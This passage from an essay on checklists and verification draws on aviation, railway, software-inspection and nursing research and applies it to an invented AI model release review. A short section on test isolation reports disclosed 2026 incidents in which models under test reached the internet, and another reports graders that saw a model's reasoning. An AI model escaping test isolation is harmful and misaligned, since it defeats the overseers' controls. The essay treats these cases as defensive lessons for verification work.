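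Across all three categories, people trapped 161 deviations, or 18%. The rate was 35% for primary procedures, 14% for checklists and 6% for monitoring. Crews did better with wrongly set systems, the kind of mistake that a flow and a checklist together should catch, but 30 of 62 still went uncorrected. Dismukes and Berman do not say how many of the other 32 were found through a checklist, so it is unclear how much the checklists contributed.

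Correction rates also differed by rank. Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12.1% of those that captains made. Berman, observing from the jump seat, could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to speak up.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Berman was the only observer on each flight, so there was no second set of notes to compare with his. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at an item, but their eyes did not always point the same way. He was sometimes too busy writing to see everything, and he recorded more checklist and primary-procedure deviations on the aircraft he knew best. Knowing he was there may also have made the crews more careful than usual.

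The 18% figure is probably harsh, because Berman tried to record even the smallest deviations, some of which a pilot may reasonably let pass. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier study of airline flights that found a trapping rate of 36%, and a simulator study in which crews detected and dealt with 63% of errors. They suspect the other observers left out many minor deviations, and that a simulator does not reproduce all the pressures of a real flight.

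The number of deviations also needs to be compared with the number of opportunities for error. At one airline, the checklists for a single flight contained 197 challenges and responses. The crews in the study averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, or about 1.6 per 100 challenges and responses. Because pilots can get each challenge or response wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman estimate that the rate per opportunity is probably well under 1%.

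That low rate is less reassuring about skipped flows, because a crew can skip a flow only once per checklist. The same airline used ten checklists on a flight. If the other airlines used as many, the 60 flights included about 600 checklists, and the 48 cases are 8% of them. The true share would be higher if some of those checklists had no flow before them. Dismukes and Berman report that crews ran the in-range checklist as read-do in most cases.

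Few of these shortcuts had visible consequences. Dismukes and Berman traced what followed from 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no effect they could see, and 44 left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. Only one of those 44 deviations was a crew running a flow-then-check procedure as read-do. Most settings are right most of the time, and aircraft have other safeguards, so a crew can skip flows for years without learning that it has given up a layer of protection.

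### Why crews skip the flow

Dismukes and Berman think the design of the lists is partly to blame. One checklist in the study repeated almost every item in the flow before it, and they suggest pilots found it simpler to go through the items once, with the card in hand. Time pressure may have added to the temptation. In their article, they observe that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time. They advise airlines to cut excessive repetition, explain why the remaining items need a second look, and specify which answers a pilot may give from memory.

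This explanation fits what they saw, but they call their accounts of the causes "somewhat speculative", and they had no chance to ask the crews. They also did not test whether a shorter list would lead more pilots to run the flow. Degani and Wiener's observations, described earlier, suggest that a very short list may tempt crews to recite it from memory.

AeroSafety World's *Letters From Our Readers* (2010) includes a reply from Alan Gurevich, who flew the MD-11 jet and objected that flow-then-check had never required him to check the same thing twice. He preferred to call it "do and verify", because the pilot does the work once and then uses the list to make sure nothing was forgotten. He wrote that he had sometimes forgotten a step in a flow and caught it when he read the list. He would not want to go back to reading and doing one item at a time, especially after a loss of cabin pressure.

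The in-range checklist suggests that both sides are partly right. Switching on the seat belt sign is an action, so the pilot uses the list to verify something already done, as Gurevich describes. Checking the pressurisation is already a check, so the pilot has to look at the same gauge again when the item comes up on the list. Pilots are probably most tempted to skip items of this second kind. Gurevich's letter is also one pilot's experience. He can recall the omissions he found with the list, but he would not know about any that he missed both times.

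His description does help with writing a list. "Seat belt sign: on" names a result that the pilot can see. An item that only repeats the instruction, such as "switch on seat belt sign", may lead the pilot to put off the job until the crew reads the checklist. The FAA similarly advises that crews should not depend on a checklist to prompt a change such as lowering the landing gear. Instead, the airline should tie the change to an event in the flight, such as reaching the start of the final descent path, so that the checklist only confirms it.

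### Two tasks in the Alder review

Flow-then-check suits the test of harmful requests in the invented Alder release. Suppose the safeguards team has run this test on dozens of earlier snapshots. Its engineers load the snapshot onto a server, switch on the safety classifiers, send the 2,000 requests and run the automatic scorer. They then read 50 of the answers to check that the scorer judged them correctly. They know these steps by heart, so a list that repeated all of them would tempt them to take the shortcut that Dismukes and Berman saw.

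A better list would be short, and the engineers would open it only after the run. They might use it to check which snapshot identifier appears in the server log, whether the classifiers were on, and how many of the 2,000 requests have a scored answer. The last is a representative item in the FAA's sense, because if all 2,000 have scores, someone must have sent the requests and run the scorer.

Suppose that on day 13 a hurried engineer uses this list as instructions. The engineer loads the snapshot, switches on the classifiers, sends the requests, scores the answers and ticks the three items. Nobody reads the 50 answers, because that step is not on the list. If the server had returned error messages to some of the requests, and the scorer had counted those as refusals, Alder would look safer than it is. The team could add reading the answers to the list, but any other step that remained only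 in the flow could still be missed.

A read-do procedure suits work that nobody at the company has done before, because no one has a habit to rely on. Suppose that on day 6 the capabilities team finds that Alder has crossed the framework's threshold for help with cyberattacks, the first of the company's models to do so. The framework now requires staff to limit who can use the model inside the company, move its weights to more secure storage, tell the release lead, and test the safeguards against a stricter standard. Someone should read out each step and wait until a colleague has done it before reading the next.

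This list has to be complete, which is difficult for a procedure that nobody has tried. Even in aviation, checklist designers cannot foresee every emergency. PRISM Solutions describes a 737 flight in March 2000 on which the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and heights. The captain looked through the emergency checklists and found none that applied. The company could rehearse its threshold procedure, and the release lead should expect to handle some problems that the list leaves out.

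Alder's staff have more time than a crew with smoke in the cockpit. A day after finishing the read-do list, they can confirm the most important steps, such as deleting the old copies of the weights. That gives them a second chance to notice an omission even though they had no flow. An engineer new to the safeguards team could work the same way, following the full test manual line by line and then using the short list. Which procedure is best depends on how well the person knows the work, so two people may need different ones for the same test.

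### What a list filled in during the tests can still catch

A release review lasts for days, and staff may well fill in a checklist as they go, in effect using it as read-do, whatever its designers intended. The list is still useful when filled in this way. An engineer who reads "test the version without safeguards" before shutting down the server is less likely to forget that test. After an interruption, the blank lines show where to resume. An entry made on day 9 also records that day's work more reliably than anyone's memory on day 15.

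A read-do list gives much less protection against a step done wrongly than against a skipped step. An engineer who believes the server is running snapshot B when it is still running A will test the wrong snapshot and write "B" on the list, because the work and the entry rest on the same belief. If the engineer instead opened the list after the run and looked up the identifier in the log, they would find the mistake on day 13, with two days left to repeat the test.

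An entry can also go out of date. For example, a tick made for snapshot A on day 10 would be out of date once the extra training had produced snapshot B. A completed item is more likely to become false during a three-week review than during a cockpit checklist, which takes only a minute or two.

Staff can fill in one list during the tests and still use a second to recheck a few critical items on day 13, once nobody expects to change the model again. The second list should be short, for the reasons Dismukes and Berman give. Its answers should come from the server logs and the saved results, because an engineer who copies "B" from the first list would repeat the mistake.

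## How a checker verifies an item

Suppose that on day 13 Alder's policy team asks whether the 2,000 harmful requests went to snapshot B. The engineer who ran the test can answer from memory, ask a colleague, look up a record, inspect the server, or run a small test whose result depends on which snapshot is there. Any of these methods could lead to the same "yes" on the checklist, but they can expose different mistakes.

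### Five ways to answer, from weakest to strongest

Most checklist items are routine steps, and memory is a poor guide to whether a routine step was done. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 incident reports from airline flights and found 75 that described a memory failure by a pilot. In 74 of them, the pilot had forgotten to do something they intended to do. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the numbers do not show how common such lapses are. Thirteen crews had landed without clearance, nearly always because they forgot to switch the radio to the control tower. Crews normally have clearance by that stage of an approach, so a pilot who wonders whether they received it may mistake the memory of earlier landings for a memory of this one. An engineer who has loaded dozens of snapshots could make the same mistake about Alder.

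Another person's word helps if that person was closer to the work, but the checker then inherits their mistakes. The message can also get garbled. Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2019), in *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, found that talk-back, in which the listener repeats the message, halved communication errors in an experiment for the railways. Talk-back shows that the message arrived intact, but if the colleague wrongly believes that the server was running B, both people will say "B".

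A record can be wrong from the start, even though it does not fade as memory does. Before the Helios Airways crash of 2005, a ground engineer tested the aircraft's cabin for pressure leaks. According to the Greek investigators' report, AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), he logged the number of a different maintenance task, one that needed test equipment he did not have with him. He explained that he had looked up a value in that task afterwards, back at the office. The investigators also questioned how he could have reached the cabin pressure he wrote down, since the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was too weak to produce it. A server's automatic log avoids slips like these, but each entry describes only the moment it was written. If someone restarted Alder's server with snapshot A an hour later, the earlier entry would still read "B".

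Direct inspection can reveal such a change, but a checker can also look directly at an error and miss it. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes an operation to remove a tumour from the left side of a patient's head. The hospital had introduced a "knife check" 18 months earlier, in which staff confirm the patient and the side before the first cut. The anaesthetist, the scrub nurse and the surgeon agreed that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, when they had actually prepared the right. The consultant in charge had looked at the patient's position earlier and missed the error too. When he came back, he compared the patient with the scans, noticed the error and stopped the operation before the surgeon had opened the skull.

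The strongest way to verify an item is to run a test that would fail if the item were false. Alder's engineer could send the server a question that A and B are known to answer differently. A test that gives the same result either way cannot verify the item, however carefully someone performs it. Before taxiing, the Helios crew were supposed to press a panel that lights up the aircraft's system warnings and watch the lights go out again. The lights would have behaved the same way whether or not the pressurisation was set correctly. Even a good test checks only the parts of the system it reaches. Sending one question to one server does not check a second server that handled half of the requests.

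This order comes from reasoning about what each answer could expose, and it assumes that the checker takes equal care at every level. Reading an automatic log closely can be a better check than glancing at the server. Some items also allow only a weak answer. Dismukes and Berman give the example of whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear of the aircraft, which a pilot can only remember.

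### Looking without seeing: Helios 522

For the leak test, the engineer had to turn a selector on the cockpit's overhead panel from automatic to manual. In automatic, the system adjusts a valve that controls how fast air leaves the cabin. In manual, the valve stays where someone last left it. The test's final instruction in the maintenance manual was to return the aircraft to its "initial condition", and it listed three things to restore but not the selector. AAIASB therefore did not count leaving the selector in manual as an omission by the engineer, although it thought he would have been prudent to check. AAIASB could not prove that the selector had stayed in manual since the test, but the pilots had no reason to choose that setting, and nothing in the flight data suggested that they tried to control the pressure by hand.

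A green light reading "MANUAL" comes on when the selector is in manual and stays off when it is in automatic. The crew prepared the aircraft in daylight, almost certainly with the panel lights at their bright setting. The investigators concluded that the light should have been clearly visible, but two experienced pilots missed it.

AAIASB attributes this mainly to a tendency to "look without seeing" during long, habitual tasks. Before a flight, a first officer may carry out 40 to 80 actions from memory. The selector is almost always in automatic, so a pilot who glances at it expects a dark panel and may perceive one. The light was easier to miss because it was green, which pilots associate with normal operation, while they associate amber and red with trouble. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA psychologist, writes in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation that eye-tracking studies have shown that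 pilots sometimes don't look at all, and sometimes look but see what they expected.

Checkers outside aviation also find it easier to confirm a match than to spot a mismatch. In *An experimental study on the difficulty of error detection during drug identification*, participants judged whether a drug name or dose matched one they had just seen. They made more errors and took longer when the two differed. A checker comparing Alder's tested snapshot with the one due for release is doing a similar task, and the check matters most when the snapshots differ.

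Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots who answer by rote may not realise that they have not looked. Pilots may also answer from memory of setting a switch a few minutes earlier, and confuse that memory with one from a previous flight, perhaps on the same day. Airlines make this more likely when their written procedures do not specify whether the pilot must look again.

Experience does little to correct these habits, because a careless check, like a skipped flow, usually does no harm. If a selector is in the wrong position on one flight in 1,000, a pilot who always answers "automatic" without looking will still be right on the other 999. Dismukes and Berman think verification can decay this way without the pilot noticing.

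Finally, the wording of the item let the crew give an answer that was true of only part of it. Item 12 of the 25 on the preflight checklist covered both air conditioning and pressurisation, and the expected response was "Pack(s), Bleeds ON, SET". The packs and bleeds supply the cabin's air. Only the word "set" concerned the pressurisation panel, and it stood for eight actions. Many pilots told the investigators informally that when they said "set" they had checked only two of these, the cruising altitude and the altitude of the destination airport. The pressure controller's memory from the accident flight held a value for each, which fits the possibility that the Helios pilots checked those two settings, found them correct and answered "set" in good faith.

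The aircraft itself provided a last test, but a failed test is of little use if the people who hear the alarm misunderstand it. As the aircraft climbed, cabin pressure fell much faster than it would have under automatic control, and a warning horn sounded at about 12,000 feet. The same horn also warns of a wrong takeoff setting, and the crew seem to have thought it meant that.

No recording of the pilots' conversation from this part of the flight survives, so the AAIASB relied on its own expertise to reconstruct what they were thinking. Instructors had noted that this first officer had difficulty using checklists correctly. The general explanations may therefore account for only some of what happened.

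### Pointing and calling

Railway workers in Japan point at a signal or gauge and say its state aloud before they act. Staff developed the practice on the job, and it later became an official procedure and spread to other industries. Having to point at a gauge and name its reading makes it harder to answer by rote.

The first experiment on pointing and calling dates from 1965, according to *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013). Participants responding to one of five visual signals made fewer errors when they pointed and called first. *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) reports an experiment based on the earlier one, which also found fewer errors. The best-known figures, which Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reproduces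 in its safety guidance, come from a 1994 experiment at the Railway Technical Research Institute.

| What participants did before pressing a button | Wrong presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.38% |
| Called only | 1.0% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% |

If pointing and calling reduced errors independently, doing both would leave about 0.32% of presses wrong, which is close to the measured figure. So each seems to reduce errors further when added to the other. But these participants were choosing the right response to a signal, while the Helios pilots had to notice something unexpected on a panel they thought they knew. A method that helps with the first task may not help with the second.

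Haga (2007), in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, studied a situation closer to the Helios problem. Twenty students judged whether two shapes that appeared one after the other were the same. Ten of them pointed at each shape and ten did not, and nobody was allowed to speak. Those who pointed looked at the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others, and they looked at it for longer. In the final trial, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at its tip. Three of the ten who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who did not. Haga had expected a clearer benefit, but groups this small would have revealed only a very large one. Even so, seven people pointed at the triangle and still missed the gap.

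Later results are modest. Shinohara and colleagues had 20 people answer questions about pairs of digits under rules that could change from one trial to the next. Pointing and calling made them faster when the rule kept changing, but no more accurate. Only 2.5% of answers were wrong, so accuracy had little room to improve. In *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, Sato and Bowler tried the technique with nine British train drivers in a simulator and found a small effect. The drivers thought it was better suited to places with several signals in view than to places with one. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) are more positive. In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, they report that five experiments supported five ways the technique could reduce errors, including guiding the eyes and strengthening memory. Much of this research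 comes from the railway institute or people working with it, so independent studies of false confirmations would be more persuasive.

Pointing and calling also takes time. Shinohara and colleagues warn that a worker who has to do it for many signals may become tired or rushed, and then make more errors. A release team could reserve it for a few critical items, for example by having an engineer point to the snapshot identifier in the server log and read it aloud. A colleague in the room can at least see where the engineer is pointing.

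### Smaller items, slower checks and sensors

Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines avoid checklist items with several components or, where they can't, specify a response for each component. On the Helios checklist, "pressurisation mode: automatic" would have required a pilot to name the selector's position. The advice is sensible, though they did not test it, and splitting every item would produce the long lists that people skip. The Helios item covered eight actions on the pressurisation panel alone, and most of them probably did not need their own line, but checking the mode selector did.

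They also advise pilots to slow down, and saw some crews do so. One first officer pointed to each switch on the overhead panel as he read it out, which directed both pilots' attention to it. Another entered a change in the flight computer and then waited before activating it so the captain could look at it first. The crew kept this up for the rest of the flight. These habits take little effort, but the study could not show how many errors they prevent.

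Slowing down is hard when other people keep interrupting. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* found that nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic missed errors in several critical details when someone interrupted their checks. A set of measures that included no-interruption zones and speaking aloud reduced mistakes in programming infusion pumps. Because the nurses received the measures together, the study cannot separate the effect of speaking aloud from the effect of having no interruptions.

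Boredom and expectation can affect a person's check of an item, but not a sensor's. On the Boeing 777's electronic checklist, an item connected to a sensor turns green only when the switch is in the right position. Boorman estimated that the 777's version, which has both sensors and links to the aircraft's warning messages, would have prevented about 15 of the accidents he studied, compared with about 8 for a version with neither. Some of that gain comes from the links, which bring up the correct emergency checklist, so the sensors account for only part of the difference.

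Barshi's Flight Safety Foundation article describes some Boeing 777 crews who were interrupted before they called up the next checklist. They rolled onto the runway with their flaps retracted while the screen still showed an earlier list. Boeing responded on the 787 by linking the checklist to the aircraft's position, so the right list appears as the aircraft nears the runway. The article also describes crews who set the flaps correctly for a different takeoff from the one they were about to make. Something similar could happen with Alder if software compared the snapshot on the test server with the one listed for release and showed green when they matched. If A were still on the release list after the extra training, the software would show green for the wrong snapshot.

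### Reading documents and code

Much of a release review consists of reading reports, test plans and code, which a checker can't verify by looking at a single switch. Software engineers have run controlled experiments on how to read such material, counting how many faults reviewers find in a document.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had 48 computer science graduate students work in teams of three to find faults in two requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. Some reviewers used no set method, some used a checklist of general questions, and others used *scenarios*, each of which gave a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. The scenario readers found more faults than the other two groups. They did better on the faults their scenario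 targeted and no worse on the rest. The checklist readers did no better than those without a method.

*Perspective-based reading* develops this idea by having each reviewer take the role of someone who will use the document and do a piece of that person's work. A reviewer reading as a tester, for instance, drafts test cases from the requirements and soon notices any requirement too vague to test. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili et al., 1996) compared this method with the usual methods of professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Perspective-based reading did better wherever the difference was statistically significant. The advantage was clearer on general documents than on NASA's own, possibly because the developers fell back on their usual habits when the material was familiar. That would be a problem for release teams too.

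Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated the scenario experiment with professional developers and got broadly the same result. But *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) found no advantage for scenarios among undergraduates, and neither did Sandahl and colleagues (1998). Students may lack the skill to follow a demanding procedure, or the original effect may depend on particular documents and scenarios.

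Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) studied code reviews by 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Teams that read from different perspectives found more distinct defects than teams with a checklist, with less effort per defect. Assignment was not fully random, so the order of the sessions or differences between groups could have contributed to the result. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports an experiment in which students reading from different roles did not find different faults. If that holds more widely, any benefit of the method comes from giving readers a concrete task, and the choice of role matters less than its supporters hoped.

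On balance, the experiments suggest that asking a reader to produce something works better than asking them to confirm a list of qualities, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. A reviewer of Alder's safeguards report could tick "results are complete and consistent" after reading it attentively. If asked to recalculate the 0.6% from the saved answers and write the snapshot identifier beside every figure, the same reviewer would have to open the data. If the second run had gone to snapshot A, they would find out when they filled in the identifier.

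### An item on internet access

"The test environment cannot reach the internet" is a critical item for any cybersecurity test. Each way of answering it misses a different error.

| Way of answering | What the checker does | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Remembers blocking access when building the environment | A colleague has since rebuilt it without the block |
| Another person's word | Asks the firm that runs the test | The firm assumes that the developer blocked access |
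| Record | Reads the approved configuration file | The running machines do not match the file |
| Direct inspection | Looks at the network rules on the running machines | Traffic can leave by a route those rules do not cover |
| Test that would fail | Tries to contact an outside server from inside the environment | A route that the test did not try, or one opened later |

The hacking incidents that Meta and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, described earlier, show why the lower rungs are not enough. Engineers at Irregular, the outside firm running Meta's test, were well placed to verify the isolation, but Meta could also have asked for the result of a connection attempt before letting the model start. When two organisations share a test, the item needs a named person to make that attempt, because otherwise each organisation can reasonably believe the other has done it.

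Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,000 test runs after the harm had occurred. The review was worth doing, but a smaller one could easily have missed the three incidents it found. If each incident involved a single run, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 0.2% chance of including one. Most runs would look normal even with the connection open, because the model never used it in those runs. A checker could find an open route before the first run by attempting a connection.

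A reviewer should also not rely on what the model writes about its surroundings. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, this was an unverified claim, and the model had no better evidence than the people who had set up the test.

If the outside server is switched off, the connection attempt will fail and the environment will seem isolated. The checker should therefore make the same attempt from an ordinary office computer, where it ought to succeed. The attempt from inside the environment should use the same account and tools as the model, because a checker's account may be more restricted. Engineers often rebuild test environments, so a result from day 3 does not cover a run on day 9. Software could repeat the attempt at the start of every run, block the run if the attempt succeeds, and stop the run if any traffic leaves later.

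The wording "cannot reach the internet" also bundles every machine and every route together, much as "set" did on the Helios checklist. A better item would ask for the result and time of the connection attempt from each machine.

### An item on automated graders

The second item is "automated graders do not see the model's reasoning". Anthropic disclosed that this was false for part of Claude Mythos Preview's training.

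An engineer who remembers removing the reasoning from the grader's input may be right about the code they wrote. But if the model is trained on many kinds of task, a colleague may have written separate grading code for some of them that leaves the reasoning in. The design document would not reveal this, because it describes what every grader should receive. Reading the code is better evidence, although a reviewer who expects a line that removes the reasoning may find it and not notice that one kind of task bypasses it.

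Direct inspection here means opening the text that the grader received. How the checker chooses samples matters as much as how many they read. A small random sample will probably miss a rare fault, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Suppose, though, that a developer uses 500 kinds of training task, and the fault affects every episode of one rare kind. If the checker reads one episode of each kind, the sample of 500 is certain to include an affected one. The checker still has to recognise the reasoning when they see it, and after reading 400 correct samples they will not expect to find any.

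An engineer can automate that tedious part with a test. For each kind of task, the engineer could insert a random string of letters into the reasoning of a trial episode, then have software search for the string in everything the grader receives. If the string turns up, the item is false. The engineer should first check that the search works by running it on an input known to contain the string. Software could also compare the reasoning with the grader's input throughout training and pause training if a long passage appears in both.

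Neither version would catch a grader that receives a summary of the reasoning in different words. To catch this, the engineer could give the grader pairs of episodes with identical answers but very different reasoning, and see whether the scores differ. Some graders give slightly different scores to the same input, so the engineer would need enough pairs to tell a real difference from noise.

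## When a second check is independent, and how much it adds

Suppose an engineer has tested Alder's graders and reports that none of them receives the model's reasoning. The release lead asks a colleague to check. If the colleague only reads the report, finds it convincing and signs, the second signature adds hardly any evidence. The value of a second check depends on how many errors the colleague would find alone, and on whether they would miss the same ones as the engineer. Most measurements of these effects come from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it.

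### Independent, primed and concurrent checks

In an *independent check*, the second person does not know the first person's result or working. In a *primed check*, they have already heard or seen it. *Independent Double Checks*, an article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it, which leads the colleague to expect 5 units.

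The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) recommends that nuclear and other facilities separate the check from the operation in both time and distance. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume the operator did it correctly, even if the operator misread the label. If the verifier instead arrives later and works through the procedure alone, they have to find the valve and read the label themselves, and will probably notice the mistake.

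Some work cannot be checked afterwards. An operator may set a partly open valve by closing it and then counting turns as it opens, and a verifier who repeated this would undo the setting. Other mistakes do harm before anyone can check for them, as when removing the wrong electrical connection shuts down critical equipment. The guide recommends *concurrent dual verification* for such jobs. Two people identify the component separately and agree on what to do, and then one acts while the other watches. The verifier loses some independence but can stop a mistake before it takes effect.

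Alder's review includes both kinds of work. Deleting the old copies of the weights is hard to reverse, so a colleague should confirm the file names before the engineer deletes anything. The server log records which snapshot was used for the 2,000 harmful requests, so someone can look it up the next morning without first asking the safeguards team what the answer should be.

Separating two people does not help if both rely on the same faulty source. The U.S. Department of Energy describes at least two reactor startups in which staff had miscalculated the position of the control rods and nobody noticed until the startup was under way. The department then ordered reactor facilities to make two independent calculations. If a computer program does the calculation, two people must work out the inputs separately. This protects against a wrong input, but a fault in the program would give both people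 the same wrong answer.

The guide also requires a verifier who finds a valve in the wrong position to leave it alone and tell a supervisor, because the verifier may be mistaken. An Alder reviewer who finds "A" in the log should likewise report it before anyone repeats the test, since the reviewer may have opened the log for the wrong day.

### The multiplication argument

Double-checking of medicines began in the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, according to Westbrook's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). Johanna Westbrook studies healthcare safety at Macquarie University and campaigns against compulsory double checks. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021), an account of one hospital's move to single checks, also traces the practice to ideas about redundancy.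 Hospitals add a second nurse for the same reason engineers add a backup pump, which is that two are unlikely to fail at once.

ISMP calculates that if 1 dose in 10 contains an error and an independent double check finds 95% of errors, the share of doses that are still wrong falls to 0.5% (10% × 5%). This assumes that checkers do find 95% of errors and that they are just as good at finding the errors their colleague has missed.

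The 95% detection rate is near the top of the range in the studies that ISMP lists, and most of the other rates are lower. It comes from two studies of pharmacy work. One counted dispensing errors, and the other planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. The last column of the table below applies several of the listed rates to ISMP's example, in which 100 of every 1,000 doses start out wrong.

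| Setting | Errors the check found | Doses still wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy dispensing, and errors planted in pharmacy work | 95% | 5 |
| Simulated wrong-patient errors, checklist with a prompt to verify identity | 80% | 20 |
| Drug errors in anaesthesia | 58% | 42 |
| Simulated wrong-patient errors, checklist without the prompt | 15% | 85 |

The two rows on wrong-patient errors come from the same simulation. In both, a second nurse checked the medicine with a checklist, but only one included a prompt to verify the patient's identity, which raised detection from 15% to 80%. Improving the instructions for an existing check can therefore improve detection more than adding another checker.

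The other assumption fails for some errors even when the two people work apart. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but can be misled by the same label. In Alder's case, if an engineer typed the wrong snapshot name, a colleague reading the log would probably notice. But if the log displayed the wrong name, the colleague would copy it down too.

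Studies with planted errors can also overstate how well a second checker performs. A researcher who plants errors at random includes many that are easy to catch. On a real ward, the first nurse has already caught most of the easy ones, so those that remain are probably harder than average.

### What nurses do in practice

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. None of the studies measured harm, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. Of the three studies that the reviewers rated as good, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no such link, and the third reported only how often staff complied.

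PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply in a patient safety trade journal, counts both good studies that measured effectiveness as favourable. One was an observational study of medicine rounds. The other was a simulation, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). Emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient while researchers watched whether they caught two planted errors.

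With a single check, 54% of teams noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, compared with 100% with a double check. For an error in a dose based on the patient's weight, the figures were 9% (2 of 22 teams) and 33% (7 of 21). The vial result is convincing, but the dose result is less certain, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Even with a double check, two thirds of teams missed the dose error. In some teams, the second nurse rushed the first or wrongly reassured a colleague who had begun to have doubts.

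These pairs found more errors than expected from two independent checks. If each nurse has a 9% chance of noticing the dose error, an independent pair should notice it 17% of the time. The same calculation gives 79% for the vial error. The groups were small, so luck could have affected the results. But talking can also help, because someone with a vague doubt may act on it after a colleague agrees.

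Westbrook and her colleagues observed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and described the procedure step by step. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but the check was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%, and almost all the other checks were primed.

A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing errors, so the rates were high. Among doses for which policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that got one and 71 per 100 that did not.

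This is good evidence that primed checks reduced errors by far less than ISMP calculates, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses had an incomplete check or none, and nurses may have skipped the check on doses they considered safe. The study could not test independent checks because nurses made so few of them.

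The result was different when the policy let nurses decide whether to have a dose double-checked. They asked for a check on 416 of these 1,577 doses, and there were 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with the check. All but seven of these checks were primed, so a primed check may be useful when someone asks for it because they are unsure. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask.

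Each compulsory check also occupied the second nurse for an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for that nurse. Westbrook argues that hospitals should let nurses judge when a second check is worthwhile and spend the time saved on other care.

Leah Konwinski and colleagues (2024) studied a 24-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States that replaced independent double checks with single checks. Across 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months, they found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. Double checks had taken an average of 9.7 minutes, while single checks took 1.94. Support for single checking among the unit's nurses rose from 59% to 94%.

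The result suggests that the double checks were not preventing many serious errors. However, the unit counted only errors that staff reported, so if single checks let more errors through unnoticed, the count might not show it.

### The trial of enforced independence

Westbrook's team tested independence directly in a randomised simulation published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions. In each session they gave some medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors among the medicines, giving the nurses 640 opportunities to find one.

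| Nurses | Errors found with single checks | Errors found with independent double checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Overall, independent double checks found about 11 more errors in every 100. The gain came from the experienced nurses. Among less experienced nurses, double-checking appeared to do worse, but the difference was not statistically significant and almost disappeared after adjustment. Double-checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

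The researchers also looked for *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with someone else. They compared how many errors a nurse found alone and as the first of two checkers. Among less experienced nurses, detection was 26% higher when they worked alone. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check next may feel less need to check carefully.

Westbrook writes that nurses in this trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. She presumably means this comparison for nurses of all experience levels, since two checkers together found more errors than one. Her article also reports that nurses overwhelmingly considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward.

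Other research suggests more reasons why second checks disappoint. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. ISMP adds that people trust a colleague too much, or stop looking once the first few details seem right. In a 2016 study it mentions, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together. A policy that requires independence will not achieve much if most staff think checking together is better.

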